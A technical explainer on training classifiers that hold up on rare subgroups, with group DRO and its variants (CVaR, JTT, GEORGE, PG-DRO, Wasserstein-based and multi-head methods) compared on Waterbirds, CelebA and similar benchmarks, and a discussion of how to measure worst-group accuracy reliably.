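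Suppose a linear model is trained on two examples, one with features (1, 0, 1) and target 1, the other with features (0, 1, 1) and target −1. For any number t, the parameters (1 − t, −1 − t, t) fit both examples exactly. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's features to the parameters, so training that starts from zero can reach only parameters of the form (a, b, a + b). The only exact fit of this form is (1, −1, 0). If the second example is given ten times the weight, training takes a different path but still ends at this fit.

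Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed balancing weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that very wide neural networks trained on squared error with reweighted examples make almost the same predictions as under ERM, provided the example weights settle at positive values. In linear classification with the log loss, the parameters keep growing, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier whatever the example weights.

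A small penalty doesn't change this much. For very wide networks trained with squared error, if the average training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most O(√ε). The group weights can therefore make a large difference only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. On the six images, all three methods still reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10.

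These theorems explain the CelebA result under standard training, but not the difference on Waterbirds. They assume linear models or extremely wide networks, and the results without a penalty also assume training that continues indefinitely, so ordinary networks trained for a limited time may behave differently. The theorems show that a small penalty can't change much, but not that a large one will help. Zhai and colleagues suggest other ways to change the final model, such as more data, better pretraining, or a loss that leaves a wider margin around small groups.

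### Tuning the regularisation

A developer has to choose the penalty λ, the number of passes, the learning rate and C. A sensible first step is to train with ERM at the usual settings and record training and validation accuracy for each group, then train with group DRO at C = 0 and several widely spaced penalties. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.0001, 0.1 and 1.0 on Waterbirds. For each penalty, they used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, from 0.001 at the weakest penalty to 0.00001 at the strongest.

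Saving the model after every pass lets the developer test early stopping without training again. After finding the penalty and number of passes with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, the developer can try values of C from 0 to 5. (Choosing these settings without group labels is harder.) The accuracies for each group suggest what to change:

| Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Likely problem | What to try |
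|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% in every group | Low in a small group | Too little regularisation | Larger λ or fewer passes |
| Low in a small group | Similarly low in that group | Too much regularisation, or too little weight on the group | Smaller λ or more passes, after checking the group weights |
| High in every group | Clearly lower in small groups than in large ones | Unequal generalisation gaps | Larger C |
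| Lower in large groups than in small ones | Lower in large groups than in small ones | C is too large | Smaller C |

ERM on CelebA with the strong penalty fits the second row, with 40.4% accuracy in training and 37.8% in testing. Group DRO reached 93.4% and 86.7% with the same penalty, so ERM's low accuracy came from putting too little weight on the rare group.

Lower average accuracy may come from the model relying less on a spurious feature, so it doesn't by itself mean that regularisation is too strong. For regression with ERM, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on data like the training data.

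An unbalanced validation set makes these comparisons noisy. A validation set made from a fifth of the Waterbirds data, with the same skew as the training set, would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single picture would change that group's accuracy by seven points. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error would be 9.5 points, too large to detect the 5.9-point gain from the group adjustment. Developers also need a separate test set, because the best of many noisy validation scores is likely to be higher than the model's true accuracy.

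Adding random noise to the gradients is another form of regularisation. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, took the idea from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. The model should then behave similarly on training examples and new ones. They proved that private training limits the expected difference, but the limit is useful only when privacy is very strict. With privacy parameter ε (smaller means stricter) and a negligible chance of exceeding it, the difference is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). That is five percentage points at ε = 0.1 but 76 at ε = 2, the strict end of the range they discuss for CelebA.

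Noise alone has no such guarantee, and its results with group DRO were mixed. Worst-group accuracy was higher with noise than with a squared-parameter penalty on CivilComments (71.3% vs. 67.3%) and MultiNLI (78.0% vs. 75.9%), but lower on CelebA (83.3% vs. 84.5%) and iNaturalist (56.4% vs. 67.3%). Developers can try noise when the penalty doesn't work, and judge it by the same per-group accuracies.

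### Learning the settings during training

Trying every combination of settings requires many training runs. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, instead adjust some settings during training. Their method solves two linked problems. In the lower one, it trains the network's last layer on the training data. In the upper one, it adjusts the earlier layers and the robustness settings to reduce the largest group loss on the validation data.

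One of these settings, η, controls a penalty on unequal group weights, (η/2) Σ (q_g − 1/m)², which is subtracted from the adversary's objective. With two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.0, the second group gets all the weight at η = 0, 90% at η = 1 and 60% at η = 4. Another version also learns a radius for each group and lets the adversary move an example's internal representation by up to that distance during training. This is meant to protect against shift within groups.

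The penalty λ stays fixed in these training problems, although the theory also covers tuning it. The upper bound on worst-group loss has one term that grows with λ + η and another that grows with 1/(λη n_min), where n_min is the size of the smallest training group, so too much regularisation increases the first term and too little increases the second. If λ and η are equal and all constants are 1, their sum is smallest when both settings are n_min^(−1/3), which is 0.26 for a smallest group of 56 and 0.09 for one of 1,387. These values illustrate why smaller groups may need stronger regularisation, but they aren't recommended settings.

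Shen and colleagues tested the method on data with both proportion shifts and within-group shifts. In their version of CelebA, for example, none of the blond men wear glasses in the training set, but all of them do in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Bilevel, no radius | 73.9% | 77.0% | 57.9% |
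| Bilevel, η and one shared radius from a grid | 73.7% | 82.1% | 57.9% |
| Bilevel, learned η and group radii | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Learning the settings gave about the same accuracy as searching a grid, with differences smaller than the variation between runs. It is more practical because it avoids a separate training run for each combination of settings. The larger gain over group DRO is harder to interpret, because the bilevel method also uses the validation data to train the earlier layers. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 78.5% with learned group radii.

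Shen and colleagues did not test proportion shift alone, because existing methods already performed similarly on it and further tuning did not improve results. A small tuning grid may therefore be enough for ordinary group DRO. A developer who uses the bilevel method needs a third labelled dataset to measure the result, because the method also trains on the validation data.

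## When group labels are missing, wrong or too coarse

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and regularisation can't make up for missing or inaccurate labels. A hospital may have thousands of chest X-rays but no record of which patients had a chest drain. An annotator or another model may have recorded an attribute wrongly. Or the labels may be correct but too broad to reflect changes in the examples within a group.

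### Training on the worst-predicted examples

Without group labels, a developer can't calculate worst-group accuracy. One response is to choose a minimum share s of the population and protect every subpopulation at least that large, whatever its members have in common. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the fraction s of examples with the highest losses. No subpopulation with a share of at least s can have a higher average loss.

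Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a closely related adversary, limited by an f-divergence, to protect minorities whose members they could not identify. To train on CVaR itself, a developer can minimise

η + (1/s) × average of max(ℓ − η, 0)

over both the model's parameters and a threshold η. Examples with losses below η then have no effect on the parameters.

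This adversary can weight every picture separately, up to a maximum of 1/s. As Hu and colleagues showed, under the 0-1 loss such an adversary never ranks the bird model above the background rule. Under the log loss it sometimes does. Suppose the background rule always gives its answer a probability of 95% and the bird model 90%, which matches how often each is right:

| Examples averaged | Log loss of the background rule | Log loss of the bird model |
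|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Worst 10% | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Worst 5% | 3.00 | 2.30 |

CVaR favours the bird model at s = 5%, because the background rule is more confident when it is wrong, but favours the background rule at s = 10%.

CVaR is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose that, of 1,000 examples, 20 have wrong labels and a loss of 5 each, 80 belong to a neglected subpopulation and have a loss of 2 each, and the remaining 900 have a loss of 0.1 each. With s = 10%, CVaR is 2.6, and a fifth of the training weight goes to the mislabelled examples. With s = 2%, all of the weight does. A model can then lower its CVaR only by fitting the wrong labels or becoming less confident.

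Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *DORO* by discarding a small fraction of examples with the highest losses before applying the adversary to the rest. If the developer discards 2% of the examples above, the worst 10% of the remainder have an average loss of 1.65, almost all of it from the neglected subpopulation. But if the 20 discarded examples had been correctly labelled members of a rare subpopulation, discarding them would have removed the people the method was meant to protect. The developer can't distinguish the two cases by loss alone, so they need some idea of how common errors are and how small a subpopulation to protect.

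### Giving more weight to early mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), uses an ordinary model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels:

1. Train a model with ERM for a small, fixed number of passes through the data.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model, counting each listed example several times.

If the first model used only the background on Waterbirds, the list would contain the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Counting each of them 19 times gives 3,496 landbirds on water and 1,064 waterbirds on land. These numbers almost match the 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background no longer helps predict the bird.

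This works only if the first model learns the shortcut and hasn't yet memorised the exceptions. After too many training passes, the list is empty. The method also gives more weight to examples with wrong class labels. If annotators had marked 1% of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, the list would include about 35 such pictures alongside the 56 real waterbirds on land.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, collected results for both approaches. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

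| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 63.2% | 47.2% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| CVaR | validation | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 88.7% | 77.5% | 69.1% |

(The CivilComments groups here depend only on toxicity and whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, so they don't overlap.)

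CVaR improves on ERM on all four datasets, but JTT does better and matches group DRO on CivilComments. However, both methods used group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. When only 5% of the Waterbirds validation set had group labels, JTT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. On CelebA, it was still 82.2%.

The results also vary between studies. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Jeong, Kahng and Kim, follows the protocol of Yang and colleagues' benchmark and lists JTT at 72.0% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. The CelebA figure varied by about ten points between runs. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on the higher figures without group-labelled examples to check them.

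### Inferring groups by clustering

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind*, tried to reconstruct the groups themselves. Their method, GEORGE, starts from the observation that a network trained only on broad classes often represents different kinds of example within a class differently:

1. Train a network with ERM to predict the class.
2. Take each example's features from the layer before the last, and compress them into fewer dimensions.
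3. Within each class, divide the examples into clusters with similar features.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are the most likely to be rare groups. GEORGE therefore splits the clusters further and discards splits that don't separate the examples well. It chooses the number of clusters without group labels, by measuring how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the others.

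| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO on clusters | Group DRO on true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
| Handwritten digits with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

The gains are real, but they leave most of the gap open on the first two datasets. The make-up of the clusters helps explain why. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 95% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 15% of its pictures. These figures imply a cluster of roughly 355 pictures, about 300 of them waterbirds on water, so the background rule's error on this cluster would be only 15%. Landbirds on water made up about 30% of their best-matching cluster.

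Clusters that mix groups also give a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, with the test data reweighted to match the training proportions, a model trained on the clusters had 93.5% accuracy on the worst cluster but 76.2% on the worst true group. For ERM, the figures were 76.8% and 63.3%. On the original, balanced test set, where birds that are rare in training are more common, the two accuracies were within two points of each other. Developers usually have skewed data, so high worst-cluster accuracy is weak evidence that a model performs well on a rare group.

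Better features can help. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered CelebA using features from a large pretrained image network, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.4% to 86.0%, about the same as with the true groups. But on Waterbirds, the same features gave worse results than the default ones. A developer without group labels would struggle to tell which features to use.

Clustering can also find groups that nobody had thought to label. In a set of skin lesion photographs, 48% of the benign cases had a brightly coloured patch in the picture, which made them easy to classify. In 60% of runs, the method split the benign cases without a patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in the other. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.956 overall, but 0.872 when the only benign cases included were those that had needed a biopsy. Training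 on the clusters raised the second figure only to 0.881, a gain within the variation between runs.

Sohoni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect clustering to find neglected groups. A model's prediction depends only on the features it extracts from the input. If two subpopulations of a class have the same distribution of features, the model must be equally accurate on both, so a large difference in accuracy means the features separate them to some degree. They also prove that, if each subpopulation has its own Gaussian distribution in a known feature space, training with estimated groups approaches the best worst-group loss at the same rate as training with true groups. The error is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. In practice, the features may not be Gaussian, and the method has to learn them first.

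### Why the data alone cannot identify the groups

Separating the examples that a model gets wrong doesn't determine which feature the model should use. Lin and colleagues' result, mentioned earlier, shows that the training data can't determine this in general. A dataset of coloured handwritten digits illustrates the problem.

The model has to predict whether a digit is between 5 and 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of the pictures. Its colour, red or green, agrees with the label in 80% of the training pictures, but this correlation reverses in the test set. The right groups are the combinations of label and colour.

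Now suppose the same pictures and labels came from a different task, in which colour was the feature that mattered and shape was the shortcut. The right groups would then combine the label with the shape. An algorithm that has only the pictures and labels receives identical data in both cases, so it must infer the same groups for both tasks, and they will be wrong for at least one of them, however much data it has.

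JTT does well on the actual task because its first model tends to learn colour, which is simpler and slightly more predictive than shape. That model's mistakes are then mostly digits in the unusual colour, and upweighting them pushes the second model towards shape. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 3.4% for ERM, 67.3% for JTT and 73.1% for group DRO. On the alternative task, JTT would push the model away from the right feature.

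The training pictures and labels aren't enough to tell the shortcut from the stable feature. Lin and colleagues add extra variables, such as the time or place of collection. These help if the shortcut's link to the label varies with them and the stable feature's link doesn't. A small sample with group labels can also settle the question, as can a developer who is able to name the shortcut. Without any of these, the developer has to make an assumption about how networks learn, such as that they pick up shortcuts first.

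*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) avoids choosing a single set of groups. It replaces the network's last layer with several classifiers, each comparing an example's features with a typical point for each class. Training encourages the classifiers to rely on different features and examples, and the final prediction combines their outputs. This makes the model less dependent on any one shortcut, but it helps only if enough of the classifiers use features that still predict the class after the shift. In the digits example, the data don't show whether the classifiers that use shape or those that use colour should get more weight.

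### Wrong or uncertain group labels

Errors in group labels do the most harm to rare groups. Suppose the recorded background is wrong for 2% of the Waterbirds pictures. About 21 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are labelled as being on land, and about one of the 56 waterbirds actually on land is left out of that group. Only 72% of the resulting group is really on land. With a 10% error rate, the group grows to about 156 pictures, and only 32% of them belong there. A model that classifies birds by background alone would get every picture wrong in the correctly labelled group, but only 32% wrong in this one, so group DRO does less to reduce the model's reliance on the background. Checking a random sample from each small group by hand would reveal these labelling errors much more clearly than checking a sample of the whole dataset.

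Group labels can also be ambiguous. Some Waterbirds pictures show both land and water, and a label that permits only one of them loses information. Ghosal and Li therefore let an example belong partly to several groups. Their method, PG-DRO, starts by training a classifier to predict the attribute from a small set of examples with group labels. This classifier then estimates P(e | x), the probability of each attribute value e, for every training picture x. If the picture's class label is y, its membership of group g is

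Q_g(x) = P(e | x) if g combines y with e, and 0 otherwise

A group's effective size is ñ_g = Σ Q_g(x_i), and training solves

minimise over θ: max over g of [(1/ñ_g) Σ Q_g(x_i) ℓ_i + C/√ñ_g]

The last term is the adjustment for group size that Sagawa and colleagues introduced. If every membership is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as theirs.

For example, three pictures of waterbirds might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of showing a land background, and losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. The group of waterbirds on land then has an effective size of 1.4 and an average loss of (1.8 + 0.6 + 0.01)/1.4 = 1.72. If each picture were instead assigned to its more likely background, only the first would be in the group, and the group's average loss would be 2.0.

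Soft memberships can give an accurate group loss even when no single picture's group is certain. A lemma by Sohoni and colleagues shows that weighting examples by how likely they are to have come from a subpopulation gives an unbiased estimate of its loss. But the probabilities must be accurate for the training data. Ghosal and Li weight their sampling by group frequency when they train the attribute classifier. If this balances the groups, the classifier will tend to overstate the probability of the rare ones. For example, it would give a waterbird whose background looks equally typical of land and water a membership of about 50% in each group, although only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set are on land.

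To isolate the effect of soft memberships, Ghosal and Li gave group DRO and PG-DRO the same attribute predictions. Group DRO assigned each example to its most likely group, while PG-DRO used the probabilities.

| How the attribute predictor learned | Waterbirds, one group each | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, one group each | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
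| 5% of the validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Labelled validation set and unlabelled training data | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 5% of the validation set and unlabelled training data | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| No group-labelled examples (zero-shot) | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Using probabilities improved results by between zero and three points. The small number of labels either version needed may be more important. On CelebA, PG-DRO reached 89.4% with group labels on 5% of the validation set (988 pictures), while group DRO reached 88.7% with group labels on all 182,637 training and validation pictures. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that estimated groups are better than true ones. On CivilComments, PG-DRO did better than ordinary group DRO, by 73.6% to 69.1%, a gap more than twice the larger standard deviation.

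The experiments on real data used group labels predicted by a classifier, not hand-made labels with errors added, so they don't show how well PG-DRO performs when human annotators make mistakes. Even the zero-shot version requires someone to choose which attribute to predict, such as background or gender. PG-DRO also assumes that the class labels are correct, since it gives each example zero probability of belonging to a group with a different class.

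Wrong class labels can matter as much as wrong attributes. In Waterbirds, three species of landbird (the western wood-pewee, eastern towhee and western meadowlark) are labelled "waterbird". When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

### When a group's contents change

Correct group labels don't protect against shifts within a group. In the earlier example, group B's error exceeded the supposed worst case once its harder half became more common. When a group's distribution changes from P_g to Q_g, the loss on P_g doesn't bound the loss on Q_g without a further assumption about how far apart the two distributions are.

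A rise in a group's error on recent examples can reveal that the distribution within the group has changed. If the developer knows what is changing, dividing the groups more finely may be enough. Otherwise, the uncertainty set has to allow some change within each group.

Jo and colleagues add a second level to the set used in group DRO:

{Σ b_g Q_g : W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every group g}

The adversary still chooses the shares b_g freely, but it can now alter each group's contents too. W∞ is a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The limit here lets the adversary move each example by at most ε_g. With an f-divergence, the adversary could only reweight the training examples, so it could not produce a kind of picture missing from the group.

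Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how much two pictures differ in content, so Jo and colleagues measure distance between the features that the network feeds to its last layer. They don't let the adversary change an example's label. They set each group's radius to ε_g = ε/√n_g, where n_g is the group's number of training examples, so smaller groups get larger radii. On Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

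The method adds one operation to each training step of the group DRO algorithm. After picking a group and an example, it moves the example's features a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved further than ε_g. It then uses the loss on the moved features to update both the group weight and the network. The objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the set, because some of the moved features may not correspond to any real picture.

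With two classes and a linear last layer with parameters w, moving the features by ε_g can reduce an example's margin, the score in favour of the right answer, by at most ε_g times the length of w. If the margin is 2, the length of w is 1 and ε_g is 0.5, the worst-case margin is 1.5, and the log loss rises from 0.127 to 0.201. Training therefore favours wider margins in small groups, as Zhai and colleagues had suggested.

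One weakness is that the radius is measured in features that the network learns. In principle, the network could make all its features larger and its last layer's parameters smaller, so that the same radius represented a smaller change to a picture. Jo and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges at the same rate as group DRO, but only for convex losses and fixed features.

To test the method, they changed only the rarest group between training and testing. In the digits dataset, they rotated the red digits labelled 5–9 by 90 degrees in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) in training and all seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test set, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its variation over three runs.

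| Dataset | Group DRO, no change | Jo and colleagues, no change | Group DRO, changed group | Jo and colleagues, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1 ± 0.3% | 73.6 ± 0.3% | 65.9 ± 8.2% | 71.8 ± 2.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1 ± 0.6% | 95.1 ± 0.4% | 91.7 ± 0.3% | 93.7 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 89.3 ± 1.3% | 90.4 ± 0.3% | 59.8 ± 3.2% | 72.1 ± 2.0% |

The CelebA result is the strongest. Glasses reduced group DRO's accuracy by almost 30 points. The new method recovered about 12 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, and it still did 18 points worse than without the glasses. On the digits, the gain is smaller than the variation in group DRO's results, and on Waterbirds even group DRO lost only 2.4 points. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the accuracy on that group also depends on a small selection of pictures, and repeated training runs don't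 measure that uncertainty.

Jo and colleagues choose the radius ε by imitating a within-group shift, without using test data. They order each group's examples by the similarity of their features, hold out the 20% at each end in turn, and train on the remaining 80%. They then choose the radius that gives the best accuracy on the smallest group's held-out examples. For waterbirds on land, though, each end contains only 11 pictures, and the future shift may not resemble any difference found in the training set.

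### Allowing larger moves for some examples

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine the same two kinds of change but limit the average distance moved rather than the largest. With a limit of 0.1, the adversary could move every example by 0.1, or move a tenth of them by 1 and leave the others alone. The set again contains every mixture of the altered groups, and the objective has three nested parts:

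minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g × [sup over Q_g with W₁(Q_g, P̂_g) ≤ ε_g of the average loss on Q_g]

P̂_g is the distribution of group g's training examples, and the supremum (sup) is the highest loss that the adversary can reach or approach by altering the group. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a neural network. The algorithm therefore replaces the limit with a charge for movement, and looks for an altered version of each example that maximises

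loss on the altered example − γ × distance moved

The method takes 100 small steps to find each altered example, then updates the group weights and the network. A large γ leaves the examples unchanged, which gives ordinary group DRO.

The experiment used Adult, a dataset of 47,621 people, to train models to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The six groups combine income with race (White, Black or other). All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data had the natural proportions. Over ten trials, worst-group accuracy was 8.2% for ERM, 56.1 ± 3.9% for group DRO and 61.3 ± 6.1% for the new method. Training against an adversary that ignored the groups and altered the training data as a whole gave only 2.9%.

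If the ± figures are standard deviations, the five-point gain over group DRO is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap was larger when Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 40–45%, compared with 60–63% for their method. But these figures use the best-performing γ, a setting group DRO doesn't have, so the comparison may favour the new method.

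The best γ in the main test was 0.0001, which puts almost no penalty on moving an example. The distance an example moves must then be limited mostly by the number and size of the steps, so the result doesn't correspond to a radius that a developer could state in advance. Finer groups could also have expressed the shift. Dividing each of the six groups into people with more and less education would give twelve groups and turn much of the change into a proportion shift. The paper doesn't compare its method with group DRO on such groups.

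### A separate classifier for each group

Jeong and colleagues enlarge the uncertainty set in another way. Their method, MEDRO, gives a network one set of shared layers and a separate final classifier, or *head*, for each of the m groups. If R_ij is the average loss of head i on group j, the objective is

minimise over θ: Σ R_ii + γ × max over i and j of R_ij

The first term trains each head on its own group. The second penalises the worst head-group pair. With four groups, the adversary chooses among 16 such pairs instead of four groups. Suppose head A has a loss of 0.1 on group A and 0.9 on group B, while head B has a loss of 0.7 on group A and 0.2 on group B. Each head does well on its own group, but the largest R_ij is 0.9, so training has to reduce head A's loss on group B too.

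This second term is essential when groups include the label. The group of waterbirds on land contains only one label, so a head trained on it alone could reach zero loss by always predicting "waterbird". At test time, the group of a new picture is unknown, so MEDRO averages the heads' outputs or uses a small additional network to weight them.

The larger set doesn't cover within-group shift, because every R_ij is still an average over the training distribution P_j of an existing group. If the difficult half of group B becomes more common, none of these averages changes. The additional combinations pair heads with groups they don't match, which can't happen in ordinary group DRO because it uses one classifier. Under the log loss, averaging the heads' outputs gives a loss on each group no higher than the average of the heads' losses there. The largest R_ij is therefore an upper bound on the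 combined model's loss on any mixture of the groups, which is the same kind of guarantee that group DRO gives.

The benefit has to come from better training within that guarantee, and in the experiments it was modest. Over five runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% under group DRO to 89.4% on CelebA, and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.9 points respectively. Across eight datasets from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, mean worst-group accuracy was 67.4% for group DRO and 69.5% for MEDRO, or 70.0% with learned weights for the heads. Group DRO with several heads, each trained on the usual objective from a different starting point, reached 67.8%, so most of the improvement came from the new objective rather than from combining several classifiers. However, ordinary training with examples weighted by group size reached 68.7% on the same datasets.

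Jeong and colleagues also tested unseen groups, which neither objective covers. In Camelyon17, a model detects tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from training. Accuracy was 68.4% for group DRO and 87.8% for MEDRO, but ERM reached 84.2% when it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 70.8% from scratch. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals photographed by cameras in new locations. On a measure that averages performance over species, group DRO scored 23.9, MEDRO scored 31.5, and ERM with a pretrained network scored 31.0.

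## Measuring the result and comparing it with simpler methods

The variants of group DRO described so far often improved worst-group accuracy by only a few points. Rare groups usually have few test examples, so gains of that size may be due to chance.

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n examples from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 56 examples, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points. If the model gets 45 of the 56 right, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution, runs from about 68% to 90%.

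Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in a group's accuracy from 90% to 93%, a developer who tests each model on a separate sample needs about 1,350 examples of the group per model. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, and the CelebA test set has only about 180 blond men, judging from the standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report.

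Testing both models on the same pictures lets the developer compare them using only the pictures where they disagree. Suppose that, out of 56 pictures, there are six that only model A gets right and two that only model B gets right. A's accuracy is 7.1 percentage points higher, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time.

### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

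The lowest of several measured accuracies can't be higher than the score of the group that is truly worst, and noise sometimes pushes another group's score below it. On average, then, the lowest score understates true worst-group accuracy. The table shows the expected lowest score when the true accuracy is 80% in every group:

| Number of groups | 56 test examples in each | 642 test examples in each |
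|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| 16 | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| 64 | 66.8% | 76.2% |

The bias is largest when the groups are equally accurate. If one group is 20 points below the rest, it will nearly always have the lowest score, and the bias almost disappears. Group DRO tends to even out the groups, so this bias lowers its score more than ERM's.

When a test set has many small groups, chance lowers the worst-group accuracy. The NICO++ dataset has 60 object classes in six contexts, such as grass or water, which gives about 350 test groups. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test pictures per group, and their ERM model had an average accuracy of 84.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. If every group had 50 pictures and a true accuracy of 84%, the lowest score would average about 67%. Chance alone can't explain a score of 37.6%, but it makes the gap between average and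 worst-group accuracy look larger than it is. Some methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 pictures, so some of the lowest-scoring groups must be smaller.

A developer can use one half of the test set to find the worst group and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen group, but another group may actually be worse, so the score tends to overstate worst-group accuracy. Reporting every group's score and size is more informative. With 16 groups, each group needs a 99.7% interval to give 95% confidence that all the intervals are right at once.

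Repeating the training measures how much the result varies between runs, which is separate from sampling error. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, more than twice the sampling error from 642 pictures. On CelebA, group DRO's runs varied by only 0.7 points, but they were all tested on the same small set of blond men, so their agreement doesn't show how the model would do on others.

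### Group DRO against equal sampling

The simplest alternative to an adversary is to sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ERM and group DRO over the same range of penalties, and stopped training each model at the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They tuned group DRO's group-size adjustment at only one penalty, to limit the advantage of having an extra setting. The table gives test accuracy, with standard errors for the worst group.

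| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, equal sampling | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 88.0 ± 1.3% | 91.4 ± 1.1% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 83.3 ± 2.8% | 88.9 ± 2.3% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 1.6% | 64.8 ± 1.6% | 77.7 ± 1.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

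On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved most of the improvement over ERM. Group DRO gained a further 3.4 and 5.6 points, but these gains are about 2.0 and 1.5 times their standard errors if we treat the two methods' scores as independent, so the evidence for them is weak. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO did 12.9 points better than equal sampling, a difference of about six times the standard error.

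Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rarest MultiNLI group at the expense of the others. That group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so equal sampling draws each of them about 23 times per pass. But it draws each image of a blond man about 29 times on CelebA, where it worked well, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

### A benchmark of 20 algorithms

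Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They tuned the simple methods as much as the elaborate ones, trying 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and dataset and choosing the best on validation data. They then repeated the training with three random seeds.

Their main table assumes that the attributes are unknown in both training and validation. Algorithms that need groups use the class labels instead, so "group DRO" in that table minimises the largest class loss. On Waterbirds, it can balance waterbirds against landbirds, but it can't give extra weight to waterbirds on land.

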